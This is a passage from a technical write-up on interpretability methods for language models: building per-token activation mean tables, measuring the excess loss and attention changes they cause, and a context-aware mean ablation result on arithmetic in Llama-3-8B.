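Splitting the text by position instead of by document doesn't solve the problem, because occurrences in one document share a topic. Suppose a token occurs m times in each document that contains it, and the deviations of any two occurrences in the same document have correlation ρ. The n occurrences are then worth only

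n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If a token occurs 12 times, all in one document, and ρ is 0.3, its mean is about as reliable as a mean of three independent occurrences. If the test set contains the rest of that document, the mean also carries over some of its topic, and the table looks better than it is.

For GPT-2 and Gemma-2, Adler and colleagues split their corpus in half by alternating documents. They estimated their averages on one half and checked their predictions of per-token means on the other. The predictions also held up when the two halves came from different corpora, including web text, Wikipedia and books from before 1919. This is encouraging for per-token means, but it doesn't show that the loss from a table would be equally stable. Web corpora contain near-copies of the same page, which a researcher should remove before splitting the documents.

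### Rare tokens

A small number of tokens makes up most of any text. Adler and colleagues found that the 1,000 most common tokens covered 64 to 68% of positions in five models from GPT-2 Small to Qwen-3 14B. Coverage hardly depended on vocabulary size, even though Gemma-2's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens is about five times as large as GPT-2's. In Pythia, coverage rose from 65% with 1,000 tokens to 72% with 2,000 and 80% with 4,000.

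In two million tokens of text, GPT-2's remaining 49,257 tokens would occur about 14 times each on average, and most would occur far less often because the more common ones among them account for much of that total.

Sampling error still adds little to the average squared error. If a token makes up a fraction p of a text of N tokens, it occurs about Np times, so its entry has an extra squared error of about W/(Np), where W is the token's within-token variance. The token also makes up a fraction p of the test positions, so it adds about W/N to the average, however rare it is. With V tokens in the vocabulary, sampling error adds roughly V/N times the typical within-token variance. For two million tokens of text, that is 2.5% in GPT-2 and 13% in Gemma-2. The estimate fails for tokens so rare that the building set may not contain them, and these need some other vector.

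One option is to leave the activations of rarer tokens unchanged. In a related experiment that replaced attention outputs with averages, Adler and colleagues changed only the 1,000 most common tokens and kept the model's own computation for the rest. Doing the same with a table would leave about a third of the positions unreplaced. Later heads could recover context from those positions, so the measured loss would probably be too low. A researcher who does this should report the share of positions replaced and check how the loss changes as that share increases.

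The global mean is the simplest fallback, but it discards the token's identity. Let D be the squared distance between the token's true mean and the global mean. Using the global mean adds D to the error, while using the average of n occurrences adds W/n, so the average is better when n is greater than W/D. If the token accounts for half the variance, W and D are typically about equal, and two occurrences are enough. If it accounts for a fifth, W/D is about 4, so it takes at least five occurrences.

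Shrinkage does better than both. It uses

λ × (average of the n occurrences) + (1 − λ) × (global mean),

which adds λ²W/n + (1 − λ)²D to the error. The best weight is

λ = n / (n + W/D).

If W = D, a single occurrence gets a weight of 1/2, and the added error is D/2, half of what either vector would add alone. With nine occurrences, the weight is 0.9. A researcher can't measure D accurately for a rare token, but can estimate a typical W/D from tokens with moderate counts and use it for all rare tokens. The formula assumes the global mean is a reasonable first guess for a rare token, but common tokens dominate that mean, so an average over the means of uncommon tokens may be a better target.

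The third fallback is an isolated pass, which needs no occurrences of the token. Its error comes from the difference between an empty context and a typical one. Adler and colleagues measured this difference by running each of the 1,000 most common tokens with only the start marker before it and comparing the result with the token's true mean. They centred the vectors before comparing them and averaged the results over all layers.

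| Model | Cosine similarity to the true mean | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.52 | 1.18 |

The relative error is an estimate's average distance from the true mean, divided by the average distance between a token's mean and the centre of all the means. A value above 1, as in Qwen-3, means that the centre is a closer guess than the isolated pass. These errors are averaged over whole networks. The isolated pass fell further behind the paper's own predictions of the per-token means in deeper layers, so it should do better in the first few. Rare tokens may also behave differently from common ones.

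The comparison used centred vectors, so it does not measure any constant shift between isolated and ordinary activations. A researcher who mixes the two in one table should estimate that shift from common tokens and add it to the isolated vectors.

Dooms and Wilhelm trained lookup vectors alongside an autoencoder, and their results suggest that isolated vectors can be improved on. In *Tokenized SAEs infusing per token biases*, the forum version of their work, they took the final vectors of 128-token prompts in GPT-2 and searched for the most similar entry in the lookup table. The learned entries identified the prompt's last token 88–98% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 35–77% for isolated vectors. They also suggest keeping entries only for the more common half of the vocabulary. Variants such as "The" with and without a leading space had similar learned vectors, so a rare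 spelling could perhaps use the entry of a common one.

### Excess loss, divergence and loss recovered

At one position, let p be the intact model's predicted distribution, q the distribution with the table in place, and y the token that actually came next. The excess loss there is

−ln q(y) − (−ln p(y)) = ln(p(y)/q(y)),

and the excess loss of the table is the average of this over all test positions. It is negative wherever the table happened to raise the probability of the right token.

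The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the same log ratio over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's own probabilities:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)).

The divergence is never negative. If the intact model's probabilities were exactly right, average excess loss and average divergence would be equal in the long run. Real models make mistakes, and the two measures differ when the table changes those mistakes.

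Suppose there are only two possible next tokens. At half the positions, the table raises the probability of the correct token from 0.25 to 0.5, and at the other half it lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25. The excess losses are −0.69 and +0.69 nats, which average to zero even though the table changed every prediction. The divergences are 0.13 and 0.14 nats, so their average does show the change. Li and Janson use divergence in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* because they aim to explain the model. Excess loss better measures how much worse the model has become at predicting text. Reporting both takes little extra work, since they can be calculated from the same two runs.

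The third common measure compares the table with a cruder replacement:

fraction of loss recovered = (L_crude − L_table) / (L_crude − L_intact).

The score is 100% if the table matches the intact model's loss and 0% if it does no better than the crude replacement. It depends heavily on which crude replacement is used, as these invented losses show.

| Condition (invented) | Loss (nats) | Excess loss | Perplexity |
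|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.20 | 0 | 24.5 |
| Per-token table | 3.45 | 0.25 | 31.5 |
| Global mean | 5.70 | 2.50 | 299 |
| Zero | 10.70 | 7.50 | 44,356 |

The table recovers (5.70 − 3.45)/(5.70 − 3.20) = 90% of the loss against the global mean and (10.70 − 3.45)/(10.70 − 3.20) = 96.7% against zero. Only the baseline differs between the two calculations. Perplexity rises by 28% with either baseline. It is e raised to the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model is choosing among.

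Zeroing the site in this example leaves the model barely better than a uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, which has a loss of 10.82 nats. Almost any replacement recovers most of the loss relative to a baseline that bad. A replacement can therefore recover a high percentage of the loss and still do damage that a user of the model would notice.

Neither percentage measures how much useful context the table preserves. Replacing activations with the global mean removes the token's identity as well as its context, so most of the 90% may come from restoring the identity. A more informative baseline is a predictor given only the current token, such as a table of how often each token follows another in the building set. If its loss were 5.20 nats, context would lower the intact model's loss by 2.00 nats, and the static table would have removed an eighth of that benefit.

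Dooms and Wilhelm instead divide the added loss by the intact loss. In the invented example, this gives 0.25/3.20, or 7.8%. The same 0.25 nats would be 15.6% for a model with an intact loss of 1.60, so these percentages can't be compared between models or test sets without the underlying losses.

### Where the loss falls

An excess loss of 0.25 nats can come from lost context, badly estimated entries or both. Grouping the test positions by how often the current token occurred in the building set helps separate these causes. If the excess loss is concentrated on tokens with few occurrences, poor estimates are one likely cause, and the researcher can check by rebuilding the table on half the text. When sampling error is small, its effect on the loss should be roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of tokens used to build the table. If the excess loss were 0.27 nats with one million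 tokens and 0.26 with two million, even unlimited text would only reduce it to about 0.25.

Common tokens can also do badly because they draw on context from further away. Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a model on ordinary prompts, then on only the last few tokens of the same prompts, and compared the residual stream at the final token. When they kept ten tokens, the similarity after the first layer was extremely high for most tokens made of letters, notably lower for common words such as "the" and "of", and lower still for punctuation. The team suspects that the model must first combine word fragments with their neighbours to form a word, whereas at a comma it can start gathering information about the clause at once. Shortening the prompt may also change which full stops and newlines develop unusually large activations.

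The same experiment indicates that a whole-stream table probably loses some information even after one layer. Just after the first layer, keeping the last five tokens gave a much higher similarity than keeping only the current one. But the team measured similarity, so the result doesn't show how much the table would increase next-token loss.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that a model's loss falls roughly as a power law with position in the window, as context accumulates. Early positions have little context for the table to remove, so the excess loss should grow from zero at the first position. The average excess loss may therefore be lower over windows of 128 tokens than over windows of 1,024, even with the same model and site. In GPT-2, the excess loss may also grow with position because a whole-stream table averages away the position vectors.

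A model can also lose the ability to continue repeated text. Suppose 10% of test positions continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the window, with an average excess loss of 1.60 nats, and the other 90% have an average excess loss of 0.10. The overall figure is again 0.25, but the table has mainly damaged copying. A researcher can find these positions with a rule like the one in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, which identifies tokens that induction heads could predict from a matching sequence earlier in the context. That paper excludes such tokens from the training loss to discourage a model from learning to copy, but here the researcher would use the rule only to sort the results.

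The rule should have a second version that sorts positions by whether the current token has appeared before, without using the next token. Selecting only positions where the earlier sequence continued the same way excludes every case where copying would have given a wrong answer. Removing a tendency to copy helps in those cases, so excluding them makes the table look more harmful than it is.

Replacing every vector also combines two effects in the measured loss, because it removes context from both the vector at the current position and the earlier vectors that later heads read. To trace effects on later tokens, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skips a layer only up to a randomly chosen position and measures the change only after it. The same design works with a table. If most of the excess loss remains when the table covers only the earlier positions, later predictions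 were relying on context stored in the earlier vectors.

### How certain the average is

Losses at neighbouring positions tend to be correlated, because a text that is hard for the altered model at one point is often hard throughout. The confidence interval is therefore computed over documents rather than individual tokens. For M test documents of equal length, let dⱼ be the average excess loss in document j. The standard error of the mean excess loss is the standard deviation of the dⱼ divided by √M.

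A hypothetical test set has 200 documents of 500 tokens each, or 100,000 tokens in total, and a mean excess loss of 0.25 nats. If the document averages have a standard deviation of 0.20 nats, the standard error is 0.014 and the 95% interval is about 0.22 to 0.28. If the excess loss at single tokens has a standard deviation of 1 nat, treating all 100,000 tokens as independent gives an interval of 0.244 to 0.256, which is far too narrow.

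Measuring both models on the same text also makes the estimated difference in loss more precise. If average losses differed between documents with a standard deviation of 0.50 nats, measuring the intact model on one set of 200 documents and the altered model on another would give a 95% interval of about ±0.10 nats, more than three times as wide as the paired interval.

When documents differ in length, or when the result is a ratio such as the fraction of loss recovered, a bootstrap is easier. The researcher draws M test documents at random with replacement, recomputes the result, repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the values as the interval. This interval reflects variation from the choice of test documents, but not from the choice of documents used to build the table. Swapping the two sets and repeating the measurement gives some idea of how much the latter choice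 matters.

### Published measurements

No paper or forum post appears to report the excess loss from using a corpus-wide per-token table at the first layers of a named model. The experiment takes little compute, so someone may well have run it and left the number in an appendix or code repository. For now, no established figure in nats supports the claim that such a table can replace early layers, except for the first MLP in Pythia, where the table is exact.

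Dooms and Wilhelm come closest to such a measurement with the lookup table they added to an autoencoder. In Pythia-1.4B, replacing the residual stream with a reconstruction from 50 active features raised the loss by 7.6% at layer 12, 8.1% at layer 16 and 15.5% at layer 20. With the table, the increases were 4.5%, 5.5% and 12.1%. These layers are deep in the network, the autoencoders had seen only 70 million training tokens, and the features supplied the context, so the loss from the table alone could be far higher.

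The most relevant loss measurements come from *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a forum post about a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. It tests how much of the benefit of two induction heads in the second layer survives when their inputs carry only specified information. Loss is measured only at positions where the current token is on a list of tokens after which induction is especially helpful. Replacing the two heads' outputs with their outputs on an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The post scores less drastic replacements by the percentage of this 0.053 increase that they avoid, which can be above 100 or below zero.

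In the first experiments, the heads received the real token embeddings while the rest of their input came from the unrelated text. Restricting the values in this way restored 90% of the difference, and restricting the queries restored 51%. A second version also included the first-layer heads' output from attending to the current position, with attention weights taken from the unrelated text. This raised the figures to 97% for values and 76% for queries.

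| Real information in the input | Values | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 90% | 51% |
| Embedding and first-layer output from the current token | 97% | 76% |

The gain in the second row comes from information about the current token that the raw embedding lacks. A per-token mean of the residual stream includes this information, because it averages the first layer's attention output along with the embedding. For this model, a table would probably be a better substitute than the raw embedding and might preserve almost all of what the induction heads copy.

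The figure for queries is harder to interpret. Including the two preceding tokens raised it from 76% to 87%, so the heads use some nearby context to decide where to attend. But the method caused some of the remaining shortfall. Three first-layer heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token, wherever those are. All copies have the same embedding, so these heads produce nearly the same output as if they had attended only to the current position. Attention weights taken from another text, however, fall on the wrong positions. Treating the three heads as if they attended only to the current token raised the figure to 97%. A per-token mean would capture much of their output without this correction, because that output hardly varies between occurrences of the token.

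The keys, by contrast, have to carry the identity of the preceding token. Keeping only that identity, through one previous-token head, restored 79%. A whole-stream table after the first layer would delete that information.

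## How does the replacement change later attention patterns?

A static table can change where later heads attend, what they copy from those positions, or both, and excess loss doesn't distinguish between these cases. Each attention score depends on just two vectors, so a researcher can work out the table's effect on it term by term.

### The three lost terms

Write the live activation at position i as xᵢ = mᵢ + dᵢ, where mᵢ is the per-token mean for the token there (no longer an MLP output, as in earlier formulas) and dᵢ is the within-token deviation. Let W combine a head's query and key matrices, including the division by the square root of the head's width. Leaving normalisation aside for now, the score between positions i and j is

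xᵢWxⱼ = mᵢWmⱼ + mᵢWdⱼ + dᵢWmⱼ + dᵢWdⱼ.

Replacing the whole residual stream with per-token averages sets every deviation to zero, which leaves only mᵢWmⱼ. In a rotary model, W also depends on the distance i − j, but the expansion is the same.

| Lost term | What it adds to the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| mᵢWdⱼ | The current token's response to context stored at the earlier position | "Mary" matches a "token after Mary" signal at "Sue" |
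| dᵢWmⱼ | The effect of context at the current position on which tokens score highly | An "opposite" signal at a quotation mark favours adjectives |
| dᵢWdⱼ | A match between the contexts at the two positions | "Mary" and "Sue" both have a "name of an aunt or uncle" signal |

The examples come from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues. They split the vectors in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, into many interpretable features and multiplied out the scores in the same way. When a prompt mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ended in "Aunt Mary", the model predicted "Sue". Two of the interactions in the table contributed independently to this prediction. The quotation mark ended a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small). Inhibiting the "opposite" features at that mark made the model predict synonyms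 of "petit" instead of "grand".

Features like these probably form well above the first layer. Later layers may still be able to rebuild them from the tokens if the table is placed below where they form, but a table placed above that point deletes them.

Losing a single term can change attention substantially, as the example of "bank" shows. Its mean vector is (3, 0), and its live vector in a text about rivers is (3, 1). Suppose a head's W is the identity matrix and the head can attend only to "boat", with vector (0, 2), or "loan", with vector (0, −2). The live scores are 2 and −2, so "boat" gets 98% of the attention. When the table's mean replaces the live vector, both scores are 0 and each word gets 50%.

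The lost terms may not cancel out over many texts. "Branch", like "bank", has one meaning in texts about nature and another in texts about finance. If both words have the deviation (0, 1) in nature texts and (0, −1) in finance texts, then dᵢWdⱼ is +1 in both. The table therefore underestimates the score between them whenever they appear together.

A large deviation may also have no effect on a given head if it lies outside the directions that W responds to. Each head in GPT-2 Small has queries and keys of 64 numbers, so W responds to at most 64 of the 768 directions in the query's input and 64 in the key's. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) likewise traces attention to low-dimensional features that some components write into a token's vector and others read.

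To find which terms matter to a head, a researcher can compute all four in an intact run, remove one at a time and apply the softmax again. The softmax has to include all earlier positions because each one's attention weight depends on the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues point out that explaining one position's score doesn't by itself explain why the head attended there. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also divides scores among components and measures how much remains unexplained.

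The expansion describes the first attention layer after a table that replaces the whole residual stream. A table that replaces only the first MLP's output removes just part of each vector's deviation from its token's average. In higher layers, the vectors also include the outputs of heads whose attention patterns have already changed.

### From scores to attention weights

Suppose the table changes the score at position j by δⱼ, and no score rises or falls by more than ε. If the intact head gave position j a weight of aⱼ, its new weight is

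aⱼ′ = aⱼ exp(δⱼ) / Σₖ aₖ exp(δₖ).

The factor exp(δⱼ) lies between exp(−ε) and exp(ε). The denominator is a weighted average of such factors, so it lies in the same range. Each attention weight therefore changes by a factor between exp(−2ε) and exp(2ε).

| Largest score change, ε | Limits on the factor | Most attention that can move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 to 2.72 | 24% |
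| 1 | 0.14 to 7.39 | 46% |
| 2 | 0.02 to 54.6 | 76% |

The last column is tanh(ε/2), the largest share of a head's attention that can move between positions. With ε = 0.5, a group of positions could go from 38% to 62% of the attention in the worst case.

These limits can be far too loose because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. If every score rises by 3, the attention pattern stays the same, but the limit for ε = 3 would allow a weight to grow 403-fold. Setting ε to half the gap between the largest and smallest δⱼ can give a tighter limit.

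### Why normalisation adds a second error

A table can harm even a head that ignores all deviations, contrary to what the expansion so far suggests, because layer normalisation depends on vector length and a per-token mean is shorter than the typical vector it averages. The average squared length of a token's live vectors equals the squared length of their mean plus the within-token variance.

In the simplified normalisation that only divides by length, let rᵢ be the length of the live vector and tᵢ the length of its per-token mean. Absorbing constants into W, the two scores are

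live: (mᵢ + dᵢ)W(mⱼ + dⱼ) / (rᵢrⱼ)

table: mᵢWmⱼ / (tᵢtⱼ).

The table removes the three terms that contain deviations and multiplies the remaining term by rᵢrⱼ/(tᵢtⱼ), which is usually greater than 1. If the within-token variance equals the squared length of the mean, and all live vectors for a token have the same length, then r is √2 times t at both positions and the token-only score doubles. If a head's scores don't depend on the deviations and its live scores for two positions are 2 and 0, it puts 88% of its attention on the first position. With the table, the scores become 4 and 0, and that share rises to 98%.

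Adler and colleagues' measurements imply typical cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.90, which would make the token-only scores roughly 1.2 to 1.9 times as large. The factor also differs between tokens. Activations for common words tend to vary more between contexts, so normalisation enlarges their means more, which can change how these words rank against rare ones.

Lengthening the table's entries wouldn't correct this, because the next normalisation would remove the extra length. One solution is to average the vectors after normalisation and insert those averages at the same point. A researcher who only wants to separate the two errors can keep the ordinary table and divide by the live lengths from an intact run. The scores then lack only the three deviation terms, although the live lengths still depend slightly on context.

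The normalisation scale can have a considerable effect. Baroni and colleagues estimated each attention head's direct effect on the scores of the correct next tokens in GPT-2 Small. Treating the final normalisation's scale as fixed gave errors averaging 49% of the size of the true effects. This result concerns the model's output, not its attention scores, but it is a reason to measure the scale's effect before ignoring it.

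### What happens to an induction head

After a sequence A B … A, induction heads predict B. Kamath and colleagues studied induction in the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Heads at "Sally" attended to the first "Aunt" and added features, including one meaning "last token was Aunt".

This information is part of the deviation at "Sally", because most occurrences of the name don't follow "Aunt". In the simplest kind of induction head, the second "Aunt" matches this tag through the term mᵢWdⱼ. Suppose the tag gives "Sally" a score of 6 and 99 other positions score 0, so "Sally" gets 80% of the attention. If a whole-stream table removed the tag completely, "Sally" would get 1%, the same as every other position.

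A real table keeps a trace of the tag because it averages over all occurrences of "Sally" in the building set, whatever word precedes them. If "Aunt" precedes 10% of them, the average tag contributes 0.6 and "Sally" gets 1.8% of the attention. If "Los" precedes "Angeles" 95% of the time, the average tag contributes 5.7 and "Angeles" gets 75%. The head at "Los" would then attend to "Angeles" almost as before, but it would also do so where "Angeles" followed some other word.

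If "Sally" appears once after "Aunt" and once after "Cousin", the table gives both occurrences the same content key. A rotary head can still distinguish them by distance, but distance doesn't indicate which one followed "Aunt".

According to Olsson and colleagues, where an induction head attends depends little on the identity of the attended token. The key has to carry information about the preceding token, which a single ordinary attention layer can't supply because each score depends only on the tokens at the two positions being compared. They tested this by changing the architecture so that each key became a learned mixture of the current and previous tokens' keys. One-layer models with this change showed the sharp gain in using earlier context that otherwise required at least two layers.

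A table at the input of such a model would leave induction possible because the mixing happens above the table. The same is true of a rotary model whose previous-token head is above the table. Olsson and colleagues include a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research on two-layer models without MLPs. In that replication, making the previous-token head always attend to the previous position recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by ablating the head, so the head needed almost no information about context to determine where to attend.

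Scherlis also replaced the induction head's scores with a rule that let the head attend only to the start of the text and to tokens that exactly completed an A B … A pattern. This avoided about 65% of the loss added by ablating the head. Extending the rule to A B C … A B matches avoided another 10%. Longer matches depend partly on dᵢWdⱼ because they require the preceding token at both the current and earlier positions. In these small models, most of the benefit came from single-token matches, which need context only in the key.

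GPT-2 may also use a second mechanism, which the replacement would disrupt by removing a different term. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that an earlier head at the second A attends to the first A and copies its position vector. The induction head then converts that position into the next one and attends there. Position is part of the deviation in both the query and the key, so the match depends on dᵢWdⱼ. A table with a separate entry for each combination of token and position would restore the position in the key, but not the copied position in the query.

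The effect on Claude's prediction of "Sally" is less certain, because its attention heads seemed to combine a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. "Sally" is a name in almost every text, so a table of per-token averages would probably keep the information that it is a name but lose the information that it is an aunt's name. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the keys at "Sally" for 3–10% of the heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead, so the general search for names was evidently not enough to keep the prediction.

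### Measuring the change in a pattern

To measure how much a head's pattern changes, a researcher compares its weights in the intact model, aⱼ, with its weights when the table is in place, aⱼ′. Total variation is the share of attention that has moved:

TV = ½ Σⱼ |aⱼ − aⱼ′|.

It is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns that have no position in common. KL divergence, Σⱼ aⱼ ln(aⱼ/aⱼ′), is more sensitive to positions the head has almost stopped attending to, and has no upper limit. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each pattern with the average of the two:

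JS = ½ KL(a‖b) + ½ KL(a′‖b), where bⱼ = (aⱼ + aⱼ′)/2.

It treats both patterns alike and can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

The simplest measure is how often the most-attended position changes. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) uses a related measure, counting how often a head's strongest link joins a word to its grammatical parent. But tracking only the top position can misrepresent how much attention has moved. If two weights go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the top position changes although only 2% of the attention has moved. If they go from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.55 and 0.45, it stays the same although 35% has moved.

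An attention sink can make all these measures understate the change. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the start marker, 8% to "boat" and 2% to "loan", and the replacement swaps the last two shares but leaves the marker's unchanged. The right-hand column below leaves out the marker and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one.

| Measure | With the sink | Without the sink |
|---|---|---|
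| Total variation | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.083 | 0.83 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.019 | 0.19 |
| Top position | Same | Different |

Attention sinks at the first token are common. In a GPT-2 model tested by Baroni and colleagues, the first token received at least 30% of the attention in 55.3% of heads. A well-built table of averages has a separate, exact entry for the first position, so the sink usually remains even when the rest of the attention pattern is not preserved.

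The results should still include the sink's weight. If it falls from 0.99 to 0.80 and the remaining attention keeps its proportions, the rescaled pattern doesn't change. But the head now gives 20 times as much weight to the other tokens, so it may add far more of their content to the residual stream. Rescaling also exaggerates changes at positions where the sink had almost all the attention. Weighting each position by its attention outside the sink in the intact model keeps these positions from dominating the average.

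Averages over ordinary text can hide the failure of an induction head, since most positions don't continue a repeated sequence. The prefix-matching score tests induction directly. In Aoyama and Wilcox's version, the model reads 50 random tokens followed by the same 50. The score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that came after its first occurrence. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.01. In a similar test, three induction heads that Olsson and colleagues examined in a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94.

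A sharp fall in this score when the table is used would show that the head had lost the information it needs to find the match. However, random sequences are unlike the text used to build the table, so the live vectors may be unusually far from their per-token means. The score also tests only whether the mechanism works, so measuring how often the model needs it requires ordinary text.

### Separating where heads attend from what they copy

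Even a large change in an attention pattern may not affect the loss, because the head may copy something similar from its new position or may have been unimportant already. A method from Olsson and colleagues helps separate the effects of changed patterns from those of changed content. In a full ablation, they set a head's output to zero and let all later layers respond. In a pattern-preserving ablation, they first run the intact model and save every attention pattern, then run it again with the head's output at zero and make all heads use the saved patterns. Later heads therefore attend to the same positions as before, and only what they copy can change.

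For a static table, the corresponding experiment takes four runs on the same text:

1. Run the intact model and save its loss and its attention patterns above the table.
2. Run the model with the table, and again save the loss and patterns.
3. Run it with the table, but force the patterns from run 1.
4. Run it without the table, but force the patterns from run 2.

The excess loss in run 3 measures the effect of lost content when heads attend to the original positions. Content includes both what heads copy and the vector each position passes to its own MLPs, since the table replaces both. The excess loss in run 4 measures the effect of routing, meaning where the heads attend.

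For "Aunt Sally … Aunt", run 3 would probably preserve the prediction, because the saved pattern directs attention to "Sally" and the table's entry still identifies that token. In run 4, the vector at "Sally" is intact, but the head no longer attends to it. The loss from failed induction would therefore appear mainly under routing. This fits *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, where reducing the values to token embeddings did less damage than reducing the queries to them.

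The attention patterns saved for run 3 come from live vectors, so they contain information about context. Strong attention to "Sally" indicates that "Sally" probably followed "Aunt", even though averaging removed that information from its vector. Run 3 therefore doesn't test a model that has only token identities. A low excess loss in this run shows that per-token means are adequate content when the attention patterns come from the intact model.

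The two excess losses need not add up to the table's total. Suppose a prediction requires both the right routing and the right content, and losing either one adds 2 nats. Losing both may still add only 2 nats, because losing one already makes the prediction fail. In other cases, either one is enough. For example, the live vector at the current position may contain the answer, while heads with the right patterns can also fetch it from an earlier token.

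| What the table changes | Excess loss if the model needs both | Excess loss if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Content only | 2 nats | 0 |
| Routing only | 2 nats | 0 |
| Both | 2 nats | 2 nats |

The separate effects add up to 4 nats in one case and 0 in the other, although the table adds 2 nats in both.

A researcher can split the added loss between content and routing by averaging each change's effect over the two possible orders. Suppose the full table adds 0.25 nats, content alone adds 0.08 and routing alone adds 0.12. Changing the routing adds 0.12 nats if it is done first and 0.25 − 0.08 = 0.17 nats if it is done after the content change, for an average of 0.145. The average for content is 0.105, so the two averages sum to 0.25. These averages hide the interaction between the changes, so the researcher should also report all four losses.

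Aoyama and Wilcox removed single heads from small GPT-2 and Pythia models and measured how well the models' predictions matched human reading times. They found similar results with full and pattern-preserving ablations. This is weak evidence about a static table of per-token averages, which changes the queries and keys at almost every position at once and could disrupt later attention patterns much more.

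Later heads may also compensate for heads that the table has disrupted. Kamath and colleagues suspect similar compensation in their experiment on "Sally", where they had to alter many heads to change the prediction. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, altering fewer than half as many had the same effect. The excess loss from routing in run 4 could therefore be small even if the first attention layer above the table changes a lot. That layer's effect could be measured without this compensation by forcing the changed patterns there alone and keeping the intact patterns in all later heads.

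## Has token-conditioned averaging preserved behaviour on a real task?

Token-conditioned averaging has preserved behaviour on simple arithmetic. In work presented at EMNLP in November 2025, Mamidanna and colleagues replaced the output of the first 15 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers with averages, and the model still solved almost all the three-number sums it could solve before. Their averages came only from prompts of the same form as the test prompt, so they contain much more context than a static table built from a general corpus.

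### How context-aware mean ablation works

The prompts look like "42 + 20 + 15 = ". Each operand is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the model has to give the answer in one token, without written working. To replace the first L layers, context-aware mean ablation gives position t the vector

x̃ₜ = E[hₜ(x′) | x′ₜ = xₜ],

where hₜ(x′) is the residual stream at position t after L layers when the model reads prompt x′. The average runs over prompts from the same template that have the same token at position t. The operators, spaces and equals sign never change, so only the other operands vary.

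Take the operand 20 in the example. The causal mask hides everything after it, which leaves only the first operand to average over:

x̃(20) = (1/101) × [F(0, 20) + F(1, 20) + … + F(100, 20)],

where F(a, 20) is the vector at the second operand in a prompt that begins "a + 20". Later positions average over more combinations.

| Position | What varies in the average | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| First operand | Nothing | 1 |
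| Second operand | First operand | 101 |
| Third operand | First and second operands | 10,201 |
| Equals sign and final space | All three operands | 1,030,301 |

The first operand follows only the start marker, so its average is the same as its live activation. For the others, Mamidanna and colleagues estimate the average from a sample of prompts.

Suppose that after 15 layers the vector at the second operand had one coordinate for the operand itself and another for the running total. In "42 + 20 + 15", it would be (20, 62). The first operand is 50 on average, so the replacement would be (20, 70) whatever the first operand was. If later layers used the running total, the model would answer 70 + 15 = 85 instead of 77. If they collected 42, 20 and 15 separately, the replacement would not change the answer.

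### Fifteen layers of averages

The intact Llama-3-8B got 99.4% of the three-number sums right. Mamidanna and colleagues score an altered model by its faithfulness, which is its accuracy on the prompts that the intact model answers correctly. With averages in place of the first L layers and normal attention above them, faithfulness stayed high up to L = 15 and collapsed at L = 16. So the 16th layer moves something essential between positions, and the 15 layers below it don't have to. (The paper counts layers from zero and calls this one layer 15. One of its sentences mentions 14 replaced layers, but its other figures agree on 15.)

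They then removed most of the remaining attention. In the layers above the averages, every position except the last could attend only to itself and the start marker, which did not reduce performance. In the 16th and 17th layers, the last position could also attend to the other tokens, and after that only to itself and the start marker. The resulting network, which they call the All-for-One subgraph, had a faithfulness of 0.995 on A + B + C. They applied it unchanged to other operations and to Llama-3.1-8B.

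| Problem | Llama-3-8B, intact accuracy | Subgraph faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, intact accuracy | Subgraph faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| A + B − C | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.956 | 0.974 |
| A − B + C | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| A − B − C | 0.748 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| A + B | 0.962 | 0.854 | 0.953 | 0.771 |
| A − B | 0.899 | 0.987 | 0.518 | 0.889 |
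| A × B | 0.937 | 0.710 | 0.737 | 0.503 |
| A ÷ B | 0.966 | 0.887 | 0.814 | 0.779 |

The subgraph includes the averages, so a high score is evidence that they preserve behaviour. A low score could come from either the averages or the missing attention. Mamidanna and colleagues report results for the averages alone, with normal attention in the layers above, only for A + B + C on Llama-3-8B. It is therefore unclear whether the subgraph scores poorly on multiplication because the operands have to interact early or because two layers of attention are too few.

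The intact model seems to solve these sums in much the same way as the subgraph. The two transfer layers contain 64 attention heads, and the subgraph still got 95.5% of A + B + C problems right after 59 of them were removed. Three of the five remaining heads each attend to a different operand. With 59 heads removed from the same two layers, the intact model got 98.8% right, and the important heads were the same ones. In both networks, the correct answer becomes readable at about the same depth, around layer 24.

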